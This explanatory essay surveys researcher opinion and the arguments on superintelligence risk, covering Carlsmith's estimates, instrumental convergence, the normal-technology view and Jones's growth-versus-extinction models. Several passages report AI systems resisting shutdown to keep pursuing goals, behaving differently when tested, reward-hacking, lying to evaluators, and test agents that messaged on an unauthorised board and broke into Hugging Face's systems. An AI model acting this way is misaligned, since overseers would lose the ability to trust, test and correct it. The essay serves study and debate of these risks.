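# Do researchers agree that superintelligence is a problem of the first importance? The arguments, the surveys and the limits of consensus

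## What is the superintelligence problem, and what would it mean to agree about it?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every cognitive field. Nobody has shown that one exists, though several AI companies say they aim to build one. The superintelligence problem is how to ensure that such a system, if somebody builds it, acts as people intend and stays under their control. Computer scientists and philosophers have written about the problem for decades. People also disagree about how many researchers take it seriously, and in what sense.

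Two published statements appear to settle that dispute in opposite directions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), proposes a treaty to halt work towards such systems. It describes "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is "a significant threat that should be addressed". *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam on the Responsible AI UK website, answers "Our survey suggests not". In that survey of more than 4,000 researchers by University College London, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

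Both can be right because they concern different questions. Scher and colleagues address whether a threat is large enough to deserve a response. Researchers in the London survey answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). A homeowner who insures against fire may still say her job is her greatest worry. The researchers who wrote about misuse or misinformation may have thought the risk of extinction large, small or nil, but because they were asked for only one worry, their answers don't show which.

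Each statement also goes further than its evidence. "Not my main worry" does not imply that researchers are unconcerned. Scher and colleagues support their "broad consensus" by citing only *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Its 25 authors, many of them eminent, describe it as a consensus paper, but they polled nobody else, and they report in the abstract a lack of consensus about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The paper is good evidence of agreement among those 25 people but much weaker evidence of agreement across the field.

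### The terms

The idea is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said he expected that machines, once they could think, would soon surpass human abilities and eventually take control. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

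Later definitions keep Good's idea but differ in the details. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes a poll that asked about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place superintelligence above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

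Surveys more often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a lower bar than superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey, says HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone adopts them. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, uses a much less demanding definition, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that definition and fall far short of the 2023 one, so the two surveys' dates for HLMI are not dates for the same event. They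 are not dates for superintelligence either, because a machine could do every job slightly better and more cheaply than people do without far surpassing the best of them.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people mean to give it. It is hard to do by instruction alone, because developers shape a modern system's goals by rewarding behaviour during training, not by writing them line by line. The reward only approximates what developers want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues add that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. A misaligned system may do harm without being hostile, for instance by consuming resources that people need.

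Existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The 2023 survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It is part of a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, that the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher, the first author of the treaty proposal, summed up the median view in AI Impacts' survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His summary covers only extinction, while the survey's wording also includes a world in which everyone lives on under the permanent rule of machines. The word "catastrophic" on its own can cover much smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey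 of 272 experts, gives as examples of a catastrophic outcome more than 1 million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in losses.

Researchers still disagree about how near superintelligence is, but the question is much less remote than it was. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. The same month Paul Christiano,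 a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. This is only one person's forecast, but if AI does speed up AI research, less time remains for work on alignment.

### Four claims that people run together

"Superintelligence is a serious problem" can mean at least four things.

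- The possibility claim: people can build superintelligence, perhaps within decades.
- The danger claim: if they build it, the chance of an existential catastrophe is too large to ignore.
- The priority claim: the problem deserves serious attention now, more than it receives. In its strongest form, it ranks among the most important problems there are.
- The policy claim: a particular response, such as a slowdown or a prohibition, is right.

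Imagine a researcher who builds software that reads medical scans. She thinks superintelligence is feasible within her lifetime, so she accepts the possibility claim. She gives a 5% chance that it would end in existential catastrophe. She probably accepts the danger claim too, since few people would board an aircraft with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing, yet she can consistently say that things will very likely turn out well. She wants more money for safety research, so she accepts the modest form of the priority claim. She rejects the strong form because she doubts that anyone knows how to spend very large sums usefully on a machine that does not exist, and because she sees AI already harming people. She opposes a prohibition because she thinks it would delay better diagnosis and does not believe that governments could enforce it.

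Her position is coherent, because the danger claim is about a probability. To get from there to a priority, she also needs a view on how bad the outcome would be, how much attention could reduce the risk, and what else needs attention. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely but very severe event can be as worrying as a more likely one. With a world population of about eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of 400 million people. Rendall and colleagues go further and call it foolish to ignore the concerns, even for someone who thinks they are probably unfounded. Our researcher could reply that her 5% is a guess with no record of past cases behind it, and that multiplying it by eight billion doesn't make it more reliable. This reply has some force against the strong priority claim but less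 against the modest one, since not knowing how large a danger is can be a reason to study it.

Published authors disagree in much the same way, most visibly over policy. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations, a scale slightly below that of many recent models, and would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues, who also fear losing control, ask for rules that tighten automatically when systems reach set levels of capability, and for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on capability would hold in the long run, because better algorithms would let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research between the United States and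 China. All three groups accept the possibility, danger and priority claims.

People can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the danger. Scher and colleagues point out that a person may support a halt for fear of mass unemployment, war or misuse and care little about misalignment. Some people who reject the danger claim still think AI could do harm. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown and names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger.

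Agreement also varies by claim in polls of researchers. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only 3.9% thought AGI impossible, 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. A poll this small is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but it shows how much a headline about "what researchers think" depends on which claim the writer picks.

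### What a measurement of consensus must fix

Anyone who reports a consensus has chosen a statement, a group of experts, and the share of them who must agree with the statement for it to count as a consensus, even if the report doesn't mention these choices.

The wording of the question matters because the same person can be counted as agreeing or disagreeing without changing her mind. Suppose three pollsters call the researcher with the 5% estimate. The first asks whether the chance of catastrophe is at least 5%, and she says yes. The second asks whether it is at least 10%, and she says no. The third asks what worries her most, and she says misuse.

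Many survey questions ask for a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces one such question from surveys in 2016 and 2019. The question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will at some point exist, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". If someone gives the worst outcome 10% but thinks there is only a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, their overall probability of disaster from HLMI is 5%, so quoting the 10% without its condition would double their estimate.

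Choosing the population to survey is hard. People who train neural networks know how the systems work, but they are not necessarily authorities on how a society might lose control of one, and economists, philosophers and security specialists have some claim to be included. Even among AI researchers, there are many ways to choose whom to count. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's poll, only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined its population as everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 answered, which is a response rate (the share of people invited who answer) of 21%. If the 79% who did not answer hold different views from those who did, the result suffers from nonresponse bias, and inviting more people would not fix it.

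Consensus also depends on what share of researchers hold the view. Survey reports usually summarize the answers with a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five researchers give 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, higher than four of the five answers. Neither figure measures agreement. A median can be calculated however far apart the answers are, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) plots 1,321 researchers' answers to the extinction question that range from 0% to 100%. The share of researchers at or above a threshold is closer to what "consensus" means, but it depends on the threshold chosen. Scher and colleagues support their "broad consensus" partly with the finding that 38% of respondents in the 2023 survey put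 at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome from machines that outperform humans at all tasks. At that threshold, the worried are a minority. They become a broad consensus only if a chance well below 10% is enough to make a threat "significant", which many people would accept when the threat is extinction.

How agreement is defined could one day matter a great deal. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It would last until the public strongly backed the project and a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could carry it out safely and keep control. A government that wrote those words into law would have to decide which scientists count and whether agreement among 60% of them would be enough.

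## Why do philosophers and computer scientists think it deserves serious attention?

The case for taking superintelligence seriously is a chain of arguments that different people developed over more than sixty years. Machines could become far more intelligent than people. Intelligence would not by itself give them goals that people share, and developers could fail to give them the goals they intended. Such a failure might be permanent, so people should work on preventing it before anyone builds the machine. Every step has serious critics, some of whom reject only that step and accept the rest.

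### Machines far more intelligent than people

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) points out that computers have neither limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles a second. A computer can fill a warehouse, and copying a program is far easier than copying a brain. Fast hardware doesn't guarantee good thinking, but these comparisons give no reason to think that human ability is close to a maximum.

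I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine adds a feedback loop. It would design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

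1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

All three premises carry the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no event such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research gets in the way. The timescales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers supports his first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

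The step from AI+ to AI++ is the hardest to defend. Even if every machine can design a better successor, the improvements might shrink. If the first redesign added 10 points on some scale of intelligence and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, builds his case on this weakness. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he attacks the claim that they would then race far past it. A little mathematics shows what is at stake. Let *I* be a machine's intelligence and suppose that it improves at a rate

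d*I*/d*t* = *kI*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *k* is a positive constant. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. If *p* is below 1, the percentage gain falls from year to year. More intelligent machines do better research, which pushes *p* up. The easy discoveries run out, which pushes it down.

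Exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Bostrom's 2014 model is hyperbolic. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, and that the history of research mostly counts against it. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding money and people to offset an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of its research. He also warns against extending a steep curve, as Heinz von Foerster and colleagues did in 1960 when they fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026.

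Bostrom inferred from past progress that machines get easier to improve as they grow more capable. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad answers that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence, so improvement has become harder.

One reply is that AI researchers that are themselves programs could multiply with each advance they make, as chip engineers did not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* describes a model by the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth turns hyperbolic even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate observed in the past. The foundation objects that the result depends on "mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of knowledge fully offsets diminishing returns to other inputs.

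Thorstad's objection is strong against an explosion that takes days or months. It is weaker against Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for each step, and it barely applies to Carlsmith's, which requires only machines that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate doesn't resolve the dispute, because an explosion and progress that soon levels off would look alike at this stage.

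### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He called this the "orthogonality thesis". It implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise, though people often expect it to be. Carlsmith gives the example of suicide chess, in which each player tries to lose. If programmers build a machine to play it and then make the machine more intelligent, it will get better at losing rather than discover that winning, or reducing poverty, is a worthier aim.

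The thesis is only about what is possible, and intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect harmful behaviour from machines with many different goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot whose only goal is to win chess games can't win any while it is switched off, so if it can plan ahead, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire money and hardware. Neither aim has to be programmed in. Machines with very different final goals would have the same reasons to survive, keep their goals and gather resources, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

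Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to dominate comes from evolution. Humans have it because their ancestors competed for mates and status, and a machine will lack it unless somebody puts it in. This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose chess robot has no ambition, only a goal and the ability to plan. The robot does need both, however. A program that answers one question and then stops would gain little by staying switched on, so the risk Omohundro describes depends largely on whether developers build systems that pursue long-range goals.

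Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass people is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. A machine with general intelligence might question a foolish goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would not, but then it is unclear why we should expect it to surpass people at everything.

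A defender can answer by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A machine that beats people at science, strategy and persuasion would be dangerous even if it never examined its goals. Examining them might not help much either. Rendall and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral insights, and that a machine which reached them might still not act on them. But because of Müller and Cannon's objection, a defender can't define superintelligence as better than humans at every kind of thinking and then assume that it could never think better about its goals.

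### Objectives that miss what people meant

If a machine's goals don't follow from its intelligence, they have to come from its makers. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't easily stop had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He compared them to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns.

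The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this problem the centre of *Human Compatible* (2019). People care about thousands of things and can never list them all. A machine that pursues only the listed ones will sacrifice the others for even a small gain. In Russell's example, people tell a powerful machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and it finds that the quickest way is to get rid of the people. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what humans want. Such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong.

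Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the climate story incoherent. In a 2019 essay in the *New York Times* she argued that a machine able to outwit all of humanity would surely have the common sense to know that nobody wanted it to lower emissions by killing everyone. She thinks human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and social understanding, and she sees no reason to think a machine could become superhumanly intelligent without them. Chatbots have since made part of her objection more persuasive, because they interpret vague requests sensibly and few would suggest such a plan.

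But a machine may understand a wish and still not pursue it. A salesman on commission may know that his employer wants satisfied customers and still sell them things they don't need. Training by reward can produce the same behaviour in a machine. Carlsmith notes that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. A more capable system would be better at judging which lies those are. Mitchell's point is a good reply to the worry that a machine will take instructions too literally, but a much weaker reply to the worry that it will learn to satisfy the people assessing it.

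### From danger to priority

The argument so far supports the danger claim. The priority claim also requires reasons to act now, when nobody has built a superintelligence and the chance of disaster may be small.

One reason is that humanity could lose control of AI permanently. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive an economic collapse, a war or a terrorist attack made worse by AI, but not the loss of control to machines that can prevent people from regaining it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable machine with the wrong goals might work against every attempt to correct it.

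Permanence also removes the usual way of making technology safe. Engineers learned to build reliable aircraft largely by investigating crashes, and LeCun has argued that AI safety will develop in the same way, since nobody could have made the jet engine safe before someone had designed one. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were also the last, nobody could learn from it. Smaller failures in weaker machines might give warning, and Carlsmith expects a good number of them, but he doubts that they would be enough. Noticing a problem does not solve it, more capable systems may hide the behaviour that earlier ones showed openly, and some developers may press on regardless. He points to climate change, which governments are still struggling to address even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896.

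The argument holds even if the probability is low. If the chance of human extinction from AI is only 1%, and a research programme could cut it to 0.9%, the expected saving is eight million lives out of the eight billion people alive. Scher and colleagues compare a 10% risk with nuclear power, where governments demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Chalmers makes the more modest claim that if there is even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, people would do well to think about what form it might take.

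Critics reply that reasoning like this can justify almost anything. Bostrom described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), where a mugger with no weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the trade look worthwhile. If huge stakes always outweigh tiny probabilities, anyone with a frightening enough story can claim the world's attention. The same reasoning can also be used against delaying superintelligence, since somebody could argue that it has a small chance of preventing a deadly pandemic and that every year of delay therefore gambles with billions of lives.

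The first objection depends on the size of the probability. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If the risk from superintelligence is between 1% and 10%, treating it as a priority is ordinary prudence, but if it is one in a billion, the critics are right. The objection about delay is harder to dismiss, and it shows that the size of the stakes alone is not enough to decide whether a government should slow down. Large stakes are a better argument for research, which may help whether or not slowing down is right. But the research has to reduce the risk by enough to justify the money. In the example above, a programme that cut the risk by a millionth instead of a tenth would save 80 expected lives, and the money would do more good in many other causes.

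### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report is unusual because he puts a number on every step. He considers AI systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand how power over people could serve those plans. His question is whether such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He estimates the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them:

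0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The last column below shows how his 5% would change if he replaced just one of his six estimates with the superforecasters' figure.

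| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Product with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
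| This power-seeking permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people would build these systems and how hard it would be to align them, but far less worried about what would happen next. If he adopted their figures for the top three rows and kept his own for the rest, his total would double to about 10%. With their figures in all six rows, it would fall to 0.2%. So two people could agree completely that developers are likely to build misaligned machines and still differ fiftyfold on the chance of catastrophe.

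The largest disagreement is over whether a very costly failure would grow into a total loss of control. Carlsmith estimates that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he grants that this is very far from the end of human power. He still puts the probability of that escalation at 40%, because a world that had let things go so wrong might not recover in time. The superforecasters put it at 5%. Carlsmith regards the disagreement over their low figure in the table's bottom row as different in kind and largely ethical. Someone who thinks machines might make a good future without human control could accept every forecast in the table and still not call the outcome a catastrophe.

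In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Modest changes to two premises would be enough to bring the product to 10.7%, with the chance that such systems become possible rising from 65% to 90% and the chance that alignment is much harder rising from 40% to 60%. His low and high guesses had already given totals between about 1% and 40%. The superforecasters' answers led him to lower his estimate somewhat, but not close to theirs.

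Some critics think the method itself produces low numbers. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, and even six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. People may also fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier premises had come true. When the superforecasters judged the whole argument directly, they gave it 1%, five times the product of their separate figures, which is slight evidence for this criticism. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six by then. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that even 5% implied "an awful lot of confidence" that nothing of the kind would happen by 2070.

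The calculation is useful even to a reader who doesn't trust such numbers, because people who disagree about the total have to say which step they doubt.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the steps to which the superforecasters gave their lowest estimates. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they think people will adopt it over decades, through institutions that can adapt, and can remain in control of it.

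Their argument starts from the delay between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Hospitals, banks and power companies are even slower to adopt AI, because their mistakes can be serious and they are closely regulated. Even if a laboratory produced a far more capable model next year, most of the economy would take a long time to use it for important work.

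Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Modern people control far more of the world than their ancestors did ten thousand years ago because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. Future people will have AI among their tools, so a rogue AI should be compared with people who have AI too, and with organisations that already know how to limit what untrusted software can do. In some fields, extra intelligence may not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because of chance in the first case and human stubbornness in the second.

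On this view, a machine that pursued its instructions with no common sense would cause trouble in small jobs first, and its owners would fix it or drop it long before anyone put it in charge of something vital. Narayanan and Kapoor call the fear of catastrophic misalignment speculative. They would rather spend effort on resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever its cause, than on keeping AI in a few hands. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, questions how anyone can plan for something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were dangerous even when people found them hard to conceive of.

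The normal-technology view is probably the best explanation of how someone can take AI very seriously and still put the chance of catastrophe near zero, but it has two weak points. First, slow adoption by hospitals and banks does little to slow AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish training it. If the danger arises inside those companies, everyone else's caution comes too late. Second, the view relies on small failures becoming visible in time. A machine that behaved well whenever people were watching could pass each test, and competition would push companies to give it more responsibility. Carlsmith thinks that recalls, new laws and international bans might well contain the problem, which is why he put the chance of disempowerment at 40% and not 90%.

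### The behaviour of recent systems

Much of this dispute was once purely theoretical. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, restated Carlsmith's premises as claims that she could check against the evidence. One was that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. According to Rendall and colleagues, she concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large danger or that it poses none.

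The evidence has grown since then, and those who accept the danger claim cite much of it. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can now often tell when people are testing them and sometimes behave differently when they do, citing among other sources OpenAI's own 2026 documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. This bears directly on the normal-technology view, because a test is less informative when the system can recognise it. Scher and colleagues add that current models exploit unintended ways of scoring well and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to stop them.

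In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They did it as a means to another end, the pattern Omohundro described in 2008.

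A sceptic can read the same incident as roughly how a normal technology would go wrong, with an embarrassing failure followed by an investigation and tighter controls. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so their skill and persistence at hacking are unsurprising. They sought a way to score well, and METR's account gives no sign of a plan to gain lasting power. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within days, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. The damage was far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth row. The incident is good evidence that current training does not reliably keep agents within their limits, but much weaker evidence about whether people could contain a far more capable system, which is where the estimates differ most.

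Sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor cite survey data from 2024 in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only a few per cent of working hours at most. This is consistent with slow adoption, although the figures are now two years old. Their prediction about persuasion has held up less well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems beat champion debaters at changing people's minds, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's own interests, so the result weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it.

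## Do economists and roboticists share the concern?

Economists have spent decades estimating how much people will pay to avoid a small chance of death, and roboticists know how hard it is to make a machine do useful work in the physical world. Some people in each profession think superintelligence could be a grave danger, and others think the fear is misplaced. Nobody knows how many hold each view, because pollsters have mostly asked economists about growth and jobs, and roboticists about jobs and timelines.

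### Growth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* for every year people use it, and that has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, a survivor's consumption has grown from *c*<sub>0</sub> to

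*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>,

and the chance that anyone has survived is

*S* = e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>.

Society chooses *T*. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

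Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%. Then people should continue until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. It rises because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich she already is. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption only has to rise by 57%, and people should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

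The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and consumption (*c*) set to 1 today, Jones's figures give the average American a yearly well-being of 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 today. Even infinite consumption could raise it only to 7, a gain of a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

Jones says the yearly risks he uses are "completely made up", and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is never to start, even when γ is 1.

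His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of four possible rewards.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
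| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is exactly 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. In the lower two rows, longer life makes far more difference than wealth. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy.

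Concern for future generations can make the acceptable risk even larger, which is surprising because people usually cite it as a reason for caution. Suppose the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubled their lifespans, the population would eventually double, and a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. This result depends on AI being the only way to get the longer lives. If ordinary medicine could deliver them a century later, the gamble would look much worse.

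Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, though he says waiting may be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for the effective altruism movement, adds this option to his model. It also allows for growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

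### The price of a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

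1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

American output per head is about $85,000 a year, so the sum is more than the country produces in a year, but nobody would have to pay it all at once. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, Jones thinks spending 5–10% of income each year could be appropriate. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones warns against relying on this comparison, since there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

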